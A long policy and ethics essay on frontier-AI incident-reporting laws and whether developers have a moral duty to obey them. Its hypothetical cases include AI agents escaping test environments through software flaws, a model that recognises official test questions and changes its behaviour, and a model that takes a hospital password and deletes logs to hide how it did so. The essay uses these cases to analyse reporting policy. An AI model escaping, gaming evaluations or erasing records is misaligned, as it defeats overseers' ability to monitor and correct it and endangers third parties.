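California passed SB 53 without waiting for agreement about how dangerous frontier models are. Legislators faced what *The California Report* calls an evidence dilemma, a term it takes from an international scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They could act early and risk imposing useless rules, or wait for proof and risk the harm happening first.

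"Trust but verify" is meant to ease this dilemma. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because developers have most of the expertise. But it requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check them. Legislators then have better evidence when they write later rules.

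Requiring reports before imposing a strict rule makes sense in cases like this hypothetical one. A new kind of model has a 10% chance of causing $30 billion of damage. A strict rule would prevent the damage but cost $2 billion in lost benefits, whether or not the danger was real. Reporting would cost $20 million, and the government would impose the strict rule only if the reports revealed the danger.

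| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Impose the strict rule now | $2 billion |
| Do nothing | $3 billion |
| Require reports, which would reveal a real danger in time 80% of the time | $0.78 billion |
| Require reports, which would reveal a real danger in time 10% of the time | $2.74 billion |

With these figures, requiring reports is better than imposing a rule immediately only if the reports would have more than about a 36% chance of revealing a real danger in time. A legislature that requires reports and then neglects them may do worse than one that decides immediately without any.

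SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It protects some whistleblowers, but it doesn't require independent tests or audits. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A reader might see that xAI has the framework California requires and assume that the state has checked whether it is any good.

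Scholars call such false reassurance "transparency washing". *The California Report* argues that public disclosure still lets journalists and researchers put pressure on companies, especially if the government sets clear standards and plans how it will use what it learns. That helps only if the documents contain something to criticise. Bullock proposes letting the US Commerce Department set a minimum quality for them. He also worries about Illinois's audits, because each developer chooses and pays its auditor and may prefer the firm that causes it the least trouble.

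### Confidential reporting in aviation

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report a mistake or hazard, whether or not anyone got hurt. The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that people wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and send warnings to organisations that can fix the problem.

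Reporters get some protection in return. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she didn't break the rule deliberately
- the event involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that she was unqualified
- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it

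The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, now usually over 10,000 a month, and has issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA credits it with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. But as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count accidents that didn't happen, so these figures measure the system's activity rather than the lives it has saved.

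The FAA's promise not to punish people who report voluntarily is valuable only because the FAA has binding rules and can enforce them. Frontier developers are subject to far fewer such rules, so a similar promise would give them less reason to report. The voluntary aviation system is therefore a weak argument against compulsory AI reporting. Voluntary and compulsory reporting can also be used together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law requires some reports, invites others, and protects people who make either kind.

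AI regulators could copy the separation between the office that studies reports and the office that punishes. Ansari cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to do this under the EU's AI Act and to add independent investigators. Anonymity is harder to copy because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narratives with categories broad enough to hold many reports, but a category with only two reports in a year might still identify both companies. A confidential channel would probably work better for individual engineers, who are more numerous and have jobs to lose.

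### Reports that nobody acts on

Aviation also offers an example of an agency failing to use information it had. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but failed to analyse it properly or act in time.

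There was plenty of data. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that aeroplanes and helicopters on two local routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the FAA mostly checked these events one by one for rule violations, and managers often discouraged staff from filing reports.

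If the FAA could miss such a pattern, a small state office could miss one in AI incidents. Bullock thinks Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Doing this work well is also expensive. *The California Report* cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks, although it expects the benefits to be much larger.

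A government with a weak agency has good reason to start with fewer reports, or to hire more people, before widening the duty. It still has reason to require some reports, since even a small office can pass on a warning that someone has stolen a model.

### Data-breach laws

Researchers have better statistics on data-breach laws, which make companies tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had such laws. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and because companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices.

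Romanosky and colleagues tested this using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They compared changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet, since states adopted the laws in different years. They also adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

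Later studies disagree about whether breach notification laws work. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that the effect depended on what a law required. Laws that made firms notify a state regulator cut identity theft reports by about 10%, while basic notices to consumers had little effect. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in misuse of the data over the longer term.

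The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Romanosky and colleagues also warned that breaches are hard to count, because a law brings hidden breaches into the statistics and can make the problem seem to grow just as companies start reporting it. It seems that the laws had a modest benefit at best and that their design mattered.

Kesari's results give some support to two choices in SB 53, which sends reports to a public office and leaves out trivial events. They also weaken the case of critics who would rely on lawsuits, because he found that letting private individuals sue under breach laws had only a small effect, though this didn't test liability for AI disasters. Notices to the general public will prevent less harm in AI than in data breaches, because someone whose bank details leak can close the account but can do little on hearing that a model might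 help a terrorist make a virus.

### Hospital reporting

Hospitals are supposed to record events that harm patients, investigate them and report some of them to outside authorities. To check whether they do, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' records with an independent list of harm events. Its reviewers had already identified 299 such events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

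Hospitals failed to record about half of patient harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that in 46% of the missed cases, staff didn't think the event was harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and made improvements after even fewer. Recording had still improved since 2012, when the inspector general found that hospitals missed 86% of events.

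HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded and found that they had reported only 12 to outside authorities. They reported five of the 15 events that the law or programme rules required them to report (a third) and seven of the other 79 (9%). This suggests that a duty to report increases reporting but doesn't ensure it, although the sample is very small and the compulsory cases may have been more serious.

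Narrow definitions cause the same problem for AI. The same method of checking could also work, with an auditor taking a random sample of a developer's logs, looking for incidents, and seeing how many of them the company had recorded. This should be easier with AI in that an agent's actions can leave a digital record that a busy nurse has no time to write, but it may also be harder because an agent might tamper with that record.

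### A test for new duties

These arguments and cases suggest four conditions that a reporting duty should meet before a developer accepts it without a fight:

1. The government has said what it will use the information for.
2. It can't readily get the information in another way.
3. It protects the information according to how sensitive it is.
4. The duty costs little relative to the risk it addresses.

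A company can fairly lobby against a duty that fails one of these conditions, but whether it must obey that duty once it becomes law is a separate question.

The European Commission uses the EU's compute notice to decide which models face stricter duties. If the developer owns its data centres, nobody else has the records. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, and the notice costs very little to prepare. Requiring the notice is therefore justified, but a demand for daily compute totals to six digits would not be, because officials have stated no use for such detail and the usual estimation methods aren't that exact.

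Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the software around its test environment, and a monitor stops it before it escapes. The evidence is in the developer's logs, so outsiders can learn of the near miss only if the developer reports it. A full report might take 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $6,000, which is worth spending if it helps another company fix the same flaw. If the developer had 500 minor cases a year, full reports would cost $3 million, and a quarterly table would be more sensible for most of them.

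This report could also help an attacker, so the software's maker should get the technical details before anyone publishes them, as *The California Report* recommends for weaknesses in general. The duty meets the conditions if the regulator has staff who will compare such reports and warn other developers. If the reports will go unread, as warnings about helicopters did in Washington, the duty fails the first condition, and the state should fix that before it asks for more reports.

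The stated purpose of New York's fee for large developers is to fund the office that supervises them. The second condition needs adjusting here because the fee is money, not information. The state could easily find the money elsewhere, so the fee depends on the argument that those who create a risk should pay for its supervision. The office should keep confidential any unpublished revenue figures it uses to divide the total among developers. At $2.5 million for each of four companies, the fee is small compared with the damage the law is meant to prevent. A developer should accept the fee, and may reasonably insist that the office publish its spending and the number of people it employs to read the reports.

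## Whether a company has a moral duty to obey the law

A developer that dislikes a reporting law may still follow it to avoid penalties, or because a report might do some good. Philosophers disagree about whether the mere fact that a rule is law also gives a company a moral reason to follow it.

Suppose that in 2027 a developer has a reportable incident. It ends the danger and immediately warns everyone who could be affected, but sends New York its report after 80 hours instead of the required 72. Nobody at the state office was waiting for the report, and nobody will ever fine the company for the delay. If the company still did something wrong, however small, the reason must involve the law.

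According to Hughes in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, legal philosophers usually distinguish complying with the law from obeying it. Complying means doing what the law requires, and obeying means doing it at least partly because the law requires it. A company that reports a stolen model purely to protect people complies without obeying. Most defenders of a duty to obey the law consider it *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts for something but other moral reasons can outweigh it.

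Some people deny that companies can have moral duties. An opinion piece in HuffPost discusses former US labor secretary Robert Reich's view that companies are "neither moral nor immoral" because they are just bundles of contracts. The piece replies that executives keep their moral duties as individuals when they take a job. A reader who shares Reich's doubts can therefore ask whether the people who run the company have a moral duty to obey the law.

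### Consent and the corporate charter

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke based political obligation on consent:

1. People who freely agree to obey a government have a duty to obey it.
2. The people who live under a government have freely agreed to obey it.
3. So they have a duty to obey it.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. Few people apart from naturalised citizens have sworn to obey anyone, so Locke had to argue that living in a country counts as tacit consent. David Hume replied that a man doesn't consent to a captain's authority by staying on a ship if someone carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

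Founders choose to apply to a state for a corporate charter when they could have formed a partnership or stayed out of business. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets founders form a corporation for any lawful business, so the permission they ask for is already limited by law. A company can also leave a jurisdiction more easily than a person can, because moving its registration or giving up a market may be expensive but doesn't mean losing a family or a language.

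*The Social Contract Theory and Corporation Moral Obligation* (Inusah and Gawu, 2021) explains that the business ethicists Norman Bowie and Thomas Donaldson both describe a contract between corporations and society. Bowie wrote, "In accepting its charter, the corporation accepts those moral constraints" that society attaches to it. Donaldson imagined the terms on which members of society would let productive organisations exist, and concluded that these organisations must benefit consumers and workers. Donaldson's contract is hypothetical, so it may help to work out what companies owe society, but it isn't evidence that any company agreed to it.

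Inusah and Gawu object that an agreement can't create a moral duty by itself, because an agreement to murder someone has no moral force. They think a contract sustains a company's moral duties but isn't their source. The murder example, however, shows only that nobody can acquire a duty to do something evil by agreeing to it. People often acquire duties to do harmless things by agreeing to them, and filing a quarterly form is harmless.

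It is harder to say what the founders agreed to. Anthropic was founded in 2021, four years before California passed SB 53, and Delaware has no frontier AI reporting law, so it would be a stretch to read a Delaware charter as a promise to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Defenders of the consent theory can reply that founders accept that the law may change, as people who join a club accept that its rules may change, and that a company does the same when it registers to do business in another state. That seems right for ordinary changes, but accepting that the law may change isn't agreeing to every law a legislature might later pass.

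If the duty to obey came from the charter, a company that trained a large model would have it, but a billionaire who trained the same model in his own name would not. That would also be odd, because SB 53 covers anyone who trains a large enough model, incorporated or not. A charter can therefore be only part of the explanation.

### The White House accord as a promise

When someone makes an express promise, there is no need to guess what they agreed to. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that five chief executives and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it.

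The accord asks each developer to set up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and that stop them from launching cyberattacks. It also asks for a dedicated team to manage the controls, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, but that Trump called them "morally binding".

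The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | Deadline | What would clearly break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | No such team exists |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The company has engaged nobody |
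| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | The company has announced nothing |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | No standards are in place |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | The company made no real attempt to hold one |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

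A promise gives a company a reason to act that doesn't depend on any theory of political obligation. People who think nobody has a duty to obey the state usually still think promises matter. Among the state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, and not until 2028, so a signatory that has no auditor on January 1, 2027 will have broken its promise without breaking any of those laws. Where a law requires the same thing as the promise, the promise gives the company a second reason to comply, which remains if the legislature repeals the law.

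Whoever received the promise can usually release the company from it. If the companies promised only the president, he or his successor could release them. But the signatories wrote that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which sounds like an assurance to everyone. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong mainly because the promiser has led someone to rely on it. Legislators may be relying on these companies. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, and if Congress delays a law because six companies promised to hire auditors, a company that doesn't hire one has gained the delay under false pretences.

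A promise made under a serious threat doesn't bind, so a company might answer that it signed under pressure from a government with great power over its business. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which suggests that a large technology company could refuse.

The accord contains no promise to obey the law, so it still doesn't give anyone a general duty to do so. It also lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. For example, a promise to hire an auditor is worth keeping, but it doesn't determine what the auditor may see.

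### Fair play

Another theory starts with what people owe each other for following the rules. H. L. A. Hart put it forward in 1955, in "Are There Any Natural Rights?", and John Rawls developed it in 1964:

1. If people limit their own freedom under common rules, and this benefits everyone, then anyone who accepts the benefits owes the others the same restraint.
2. A legal system is a scheme of this kind.
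3. Companies accept its benefits.
4. So companies owe it to others to obey the law.

On this theory, Hughes writes, breaking the law is like jumping a subway turnstile. The trains run because most passengers pay, and the person who jumps rides without paying her share.

Robert Nozick objected that a group can't put someone under an obligation by giving her things she never asked for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day each. Nozick thought that a neighbour who had sometimes opened her window to enjoy it still wouldn't have to give up a day when her turn came. A. John Simmons refined this in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), arguing that fair play binds only people who accept a benefit knowingly and willingly. Most citizens don't accept national defence in this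 sense, because they receive it whether or not they want it.

In Hughes's summary, George Klosko replies that some shared goods create a duty even if nobody chose them. Such goods must be worth the effort and presumably good for everyone, with their benefits and burdens fairly divided. His main example is protection from invasion. A country can't defend itself without roads and much else, so people may also owe support for those, as long as a fair procedure is used to choose which ones to provide.

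Companies can't make much use of Nozick's objection, because they seek out many of the benefits of law. A developer applies for patents and sues people who break contracts. Its shareholders have limited liability. If the company owes its victims $50 billion and has only $20 billion, the shareholders lose only what they invested, and the victims never receive the other $30 billion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls no longer thought that fair play bound citizens in general, but he thought it did bind those who had used the system to advance their interests. On that view, fairness gives a frontier developer a stronger duty to obey the law than it gives the person who cleans its offices.

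Taxes and filing fees don't fully pay for these benefits, though a company may argue that they do. The fee for a patent goes to the patent office, but the patent is valuable because rivals don't copy an invention that they could copy, and the company hasn't paid them for that.

A better objection is that the law may be many schemes rather than one. A company that relies on patents should respect other people's patents, but it isn't obvious why that obliges it to send incident reports to New York. The theory applies more directly to reporting laws, because reporting is itself a scheme in which companies can help each other. In the earlier example of four developers, one that stays silent while the others report gains $6 million from a practice it refuses to support, which is much like jumping the turnstile.

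The duty of fair play to report incidents depends on the lessons reaching other companies. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer there may learn little from its rivals' reports. The duty should become stronger if the state gets better at passing on warnings.

### Lawbreaking rivals and the corporation as a creature of law

Fair play gives a less definite answer when competitors cheat. Hughes imagines a market for widgets in which buyers care only about price. Suppose each firm sells a widget for $100 and makes $5 on it, after spending $8 to comply with some law. One firm stops complying and cuts its price to $94. It makes $7 per widget, while an honest firm that matches the price loses $1. If the honest firm breaks the law too, it is unfair to the firms that still obey, but if it keeps complying, the firms that don't are unfair to it. Hughes points out that the theory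 doesn't settle which unfairness matters more.

Some business ethicists think a company has no choice to make here, because a corporation is a creature of law:

1. A corporation exists only because the law gives it a separate legal identity.
2. Its property, its contracts and its shareholders' claims all depend on other people treating the law as binding.
3. It is incoherent to depend on the law in this way and treat the law as optional for oneself.
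4. So a corporation must treat the law as binding.

Plato's *Crito* applies a version of this argument to individuals. Inusah and Gawu recall that Socrates, awaiting execution, gave as a reason not to escape that he owed his parents' marriage, and therefore his birth, to Athens's laws. The argument has persuaded few people since. Its first premise, that the law brought one into existence, is more plausible for a corporation, which can't exist without corporate law, than for a child, who can be born without marriage laws.

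Critics can still reject the third premise. A counterfeiter depends on other people treating money as valuable, and his plan is dishonest but coherent. A company could also rely on most laws and break one. The argument is too strong if it makes the duty unconditional. Yahoo helped the Chinese government suppress journalists' rights, as described in the HuffPost piece, and a company's dependence on the law can't justify that. It is also unclear why a company created under Delaware law should have any duty to obey New York law.

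Hughes offers a more careful argument, which uses two ideas from Immanuel Kant:

1. The law creates most of the rights to money and property on which a business relies, and the business must demand that others respect them.
2. Nobody should act on reasoning that she couldn't accept if other people used it too.
3. A business that evades tax because its rivals do is reasoning that one may break property rules to avoid being a victim of unfairness.
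4. By the same reasoning, members of the public could shoplift from that business, since its tax evasion cheats them.
5. The business can't accept this, so it should pay its taxes even if its rivals don't.

This argument avoids the counterfeiter problem because it relies on a moral principle about reasoning and not only on consistency. It also allows exceptions for laws that are transparently unjust, laws that custom has replaced, and cases where obeying would lead to someone's death by removing their only livelihood. A business going bankrupt would not normally fall under the last exception.

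But the argument covers only what Hughes calls resource allocation laws, which directly define rights to use money or physical things. New York's fee on large developers is one, because it entitles the state to a sum of money. A duty to report incidents probably falls outside this category, because it gives officials information. In that respect it is more like a ban on possessing dangerous objects, which Hughes gives as an example of a law his argument doesn't cover. He thinks competitive pressure may sometimes justify breaking laws outside the category.

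A developer would therefore have a firm duty to pay the fee even if every rival avoided it, but a less certain duty to send a report. This is awkward because a missing report can do far more damage than a missing payment. Hughes allows that there may be other reasons to obey, and the danger to other people is an obvious reason to send reports.

A company that can't justify breaking a rule may still have an excuse. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, explain the usual distinction: someone with a justification did nothing wrong, while someone with an excuse did wrong but shouldn't be blamed for it. They ask whether fierce competition is like Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people with no common authority over them live in constant danger. They conclude that a firm might have an excuse if complying would put it at a competitive disadvantage,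 but only on a strong view of firms as persons. Most individuals inside the firm wouldn't have that excuse.

Even on this view, large developers would rarely have an excuse for withholding a report. If a report costs $3 million, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 0.6% of it on the report. A developer would have a more plausible excuse for breaking a rule that delayed its model by six months while its rivals ignored the rule.

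### The duty to support just institutions

Rawls replaced fair play with a natural duty, which means one that people have whether or not they have agreed to anything or accepted any benefit:

1. Everyone has a duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them.
2. The legal system of a reasonably just state is such an institution.
3. So everyone to whom it applies has a duty to comply with it.

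Simmons asked what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagined an institute that works fairly for the benefit of philosophers and one day demands dues from all of them. A philosopher who never joined surely doesn't have to pay just because the institute is good and its rules cover her. A person born in Ohio can likewise ask why she must support the United States in particular when Denmark's institutions may be just as good.

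It is easier to explain why California's law applies to a company that opens an office or sells its models in California, because the company went there and its models can injure people there. The natural duty also doesn't depend on having a charter, so it covers a billionaire who trains a model in his own name. It is more doubtful whether a company can have natural duties, but the billionaire and a company's managers plainly can.

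The duty doesn't require perfect obedience. In *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt concludes that the duty exists but doesn't extend to every application of even a just law, and that good consequences can sometimes outweigh it. It may not apply in the case of the report that arrives after 80 hours, because supporting a reporting system means keeping it working, and a single harmless delay doesn't prevent that. A developer that was late every time would be harder to excuse, because officials would have to plan around the delays.

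Christopher Wellman's theory, which Hughes also discusses, fits incident reporting better than most law. Wellman starts from the duty to rescue people in danger when doing so doesn't demand too much of the rescuer. He argues that widespread obedience protects everyone from the dangers of life without a state, so each person should do her part. Critics doubt that one person's obedience rescues anybody. Stopping at a red light on an empty road, for example, makes nobody safer. But when a thief copies a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's warning may protect people, and it may be the only warning anyone gets.

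### Laws that voters' representatives made

Thomas Christiano defends a duty to obey that comes from democracy. In outline, his argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) is:

1. People disagree about justice, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests.
2. To treat people publicly as equals, a society must give them an equal say in settling these disagreements.
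3. Someone who breaks a democratic law because she prefers her own view puts her judgement above that of her fellow citizens.
4. So she fails to treat them as equals, unless the law itself denies some people's equality, for instance by taking away their vote.

The usual objection is that real democracies don't give people an equal say. Hughes quotes Daniel Viehoff, another defender of a democratic theory, who accepts that "many (perhaps all)" existing democracies fall short of even a minimal standard. A poor voter has good reason to complain about this, but a frontier developer has much less, since companies like it can afford lobbyists. Few individual voters could have won a change like the higher revenue threshold in SB 53.

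The argument applies to companies even though they can't vote. A woman whose state took away her vote could object that its laws no longer treated her as an equal. A company can't object on that ground, because votes express the equal standing of people, and its owners and staff already have votes as citizens. Giving the company a vote too would count some of them twice. The argument also concerns how the lawbreaker treats everyone else. If a company's managers ignore a disclosure rule because they think it is silly, they override millions of voters just as an individual would, and usually with larger effects.

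The theory has more trouble with people abroad. A Google engineer in London may work on models subject to California's law without having a vote there or anywhere else in the United States. She isn't one of the equals who made that law. Her reason for respecting it is more like a guest's, because Californians may set fair conditions for people who want to do business with them. Margaret Gilbert's theory, which bases political obligation on a joint commitment among people who think of a government as "ours", also fits a multinational company poorly, because the company's managers may work under dozens of governments and think of only one as their own.

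Under Christiano's theory, the company with the late report clearly had a moral duty to file on time, because New York's elected legislators chose the 72-hour deadline. A company that decides 80 hours is good enough puts its own judgement above theirs, though on a small matter.

### Raz, and developers who know more than regulators

Joseph Raz thought that authority should be a service to the people who are subject to it. The central claim of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which he called the normal justification thesis, gives this argument:

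1. A directive normally has authority over someone if she would do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, if she followed it than if she relied on her own judgement.
2. Some laws meet this test for some companies.
3. So those laws have authority over those companies.

The reasons that already apply to a company include moral ones, such as the reason not to endanger strangers, so a developer that cares only about profit can't escape the test by saying that a safety law doesn't make it money.

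Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace the reasons it is based on. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they should act on her decision rather than weigh it alongside the arguments they already had. A developer that accepts a reporting deadline as authoritative doesn't reconsider whether to meet it each time a report is due.

On this account, authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. Raz's example was an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Frontier developers often resemble the pharmacologist, because their engineers have spent months studying a model that officials may never have used.

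Suppose a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous biological skills with a particular set of questions, and one company's engineers discover that their model recognises the questions and changes its behaviour. Their own test would give a more accurate result, so the law has no authority, in Raz's sense, over how they judge whether the model is safe. They may still have reason to run the official test, because regulators could use it to compare companies, but they shouldn't rely on its result. The American laws mostly avoid this problem by letting developers choose their own methods.

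A developer can know more about its model than the people who wrote a reporting rule and still make worse decisions about what to report. Suppose a developer has 50 minor escapes from test environments in a year, and 20 of them would teach other companies something useful. Its engineers could identify nearly all of the 20, but its managers worry about publicity and approve reports on only 12 of them. A rule that required reports on all 50 would produce 38 more, including eight useful warnings. At $6,000 each, the additional reports would cost $228,000, so if each useful warning is worth more than $28,500 to the people it helps, the company does better by following the rule than by relying on its own judgement.

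Technical knowledge helps even less when the aim is coordination. Research could not show that California's usual three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks is correct and a 14-week one is wrong. A shared schedule is useful because officials can plan their work around it and compare companies over the same period. Similarly, a compute threshold works only if everyone uses the same one, even though a developer may have an excellent argument that danger begins at 4 × 10^25 operations.

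Regulators can also combine information that each company has only in part. Suppose four developers each see one agent escape through the same software flaw. Each might reasonably think its case was a fluke, while an official with all four reports would see a pattern. A developer may understand its own model perfectly and still be a poor judge of whether an incident is worth reporting, because that depends on what has happened at other companies.

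Raz's account gives the state's request for reports more authority than its opinion on model design, but only if someone compares the reports. If the office doesn't read them, much as the FAA neglected its data on near collisions in Washington, sending them does less to help a developer do what it has reason to do. The office would then have less authority, which seems right, though a company could use this as an excuse whenever an office was slow.

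Under Raz's test, a developer is in the pharmacologist's position only if it would actually decide better by using its own judgement than by following the rule, however confident it feels. Every developer will be tempted to think it meets this test. A company that claims to know better than a rule should have some evidence, such as a record of past incidents that it judged correctly before outsiders did. Without such evidence, its financial interest is a good reason to distrust its judgement.

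Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz, argues that a person can have good reason to follow someone's directions without owing them obedience. If I would save more for retirement by doing whatever my neighbour told me, I'd be foolish to ignore her, but she still couldn't demand that I comply. This objection is a serious problem for a general theory of authority, but it matters less for incident reports, because a reporting law helps a developer fulfil duties it already owes to other people. If an agent has entered someone's network, that person can demand a warning from the developer, whether or not the state can.

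### Reasons to report if there is no general duty

Philosophical anarchists deny that people have a general duty to obey the law, though they needn't want to abolish the state or break its rules. Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right, and that this conflicts with accepting anyone's right to command them. Simmons reached a similar conclusion by examining the theories of a duty to obey one at a time and finding that none establishes it for most citizens. Raz also rejected a general duty, although he thought particular laws could have authority over particular people.

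Wolff's argument gives little support to a company that wants an exemption. He valued a human being's responsibility for her own choices, and a corporation doesn't give up any such responsibility by filing a form. Managers might object that the law overrides their own judgement, but they already accept this from their board and their customers. Simmons's argument is also weaker for companies, since he grants that real consent and willingly accepted benefits create duties. A developer that signed an accord, obtained a charter and went to court to protect its patents has done several of the things that Simmons could not find most citizens doing.

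Even so, a sceptic could reasonably conclude that these arguments don't establish a duty to obey every law. Filing patents isn't consent to all future legislation, and Raz's account applies to each law separately. If the sceptic is right, a developer's managers need other reasons to report.

Companies will usually have some moral reasons to do what these laws require that even an anarchist can accept, because they don't depend on a duty to obey the law. If someone steals a dangerous model, the company that built it should warn people, because it created the danger and can help them avoid it. It shouldn't lie about its safety tests, whether or not a statute forbids it. It should hire the auditor it promised to hire. If it benefits from other companies' honest reports, it should send honest reports too.

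A reporting law also lets officials infer something from a company's silence, which they couldn't do before. Once every developer must report incidents within 72 hours, the absence of a report suggests that nothing has happened. Officials may move staff to other work, and legislators may decide that the danger is under control. A company that knows this and doesn't report an incident is misleading them, much like a night watchman who agreed to ring a bell if he saw a fire but didn't ring it when he saw one.

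This gives even an anarchist a reason to send reports that look pointless. Suppose a company's assessment of internal risks finds the same small risks as the one three months earlier. The summary will contain nothing notable, but without it officials can't tell whether the company has no news or bad news. This reason depends on the law's existence, but it is a reason not to mislead people rather than a reason to obey.

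If the company in New York told the office on time that its report would be eight hours late, nobody was misled. An anarchist would say the company did nothing wrong, while Christiano would say it wronged the voters slightly. Their disagreement matters little in this case. It would matter more if a company faced a rule that served no purpose, that nobody relied on and that the company had never promised to follow, because a duty to obey the law would then be the only moral reason to comply.

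## How a company's position differs from a citizen's

Suppose that Clara, a billionaire, and Alder, a corporation, each train the same model in California with 2 × 10^26 operations. Clara pays for it with her own money, sells nothing and employs 40 engineers in her own name. Alder has 900 staff and sells $2 billion of AI services a year. During a hacking test, each developer's model escapes its closed environment, obtains a password to a hospital's network and deletes the log entries that show how it did so. A monitor cuts the connection before either model logs in, so the hospital is unharmed.

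The same thing happened to Clara and Alder, so most of what they should do next is the same. Each should tell the hospital to change the password, fix the flaw and stop running the test until the fix works. California's SB 53 also treats them alike at this point. It covers "persons" who train a large enough model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Lawyers could argue about whether the deleted entries make this a reportable case of deception, but the argument would be the same for both.

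Alder has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, because its revenue is above $500 million. These duties depend on revenue, so Clara would have them too if she earned $600 million by selling access to her model, and a company that sold nothing would not. New York also requires a large private developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it in its disclosure statement. This duty does depend on being an organisation. Outsiders may not know who controls a company, but they don't need a disclosure statement to know who controls Clara.

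### Whether a company can have duties of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, because their procedures can produce aims and decisions that differ from what their members think. Suppose three managers at Alder must decide whether to report the near miss. They agree that the law requires a report if the model deceived Alder and the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

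| | Did the model deceive Alder? | Did it show a material increase in risk? | Must Alder report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

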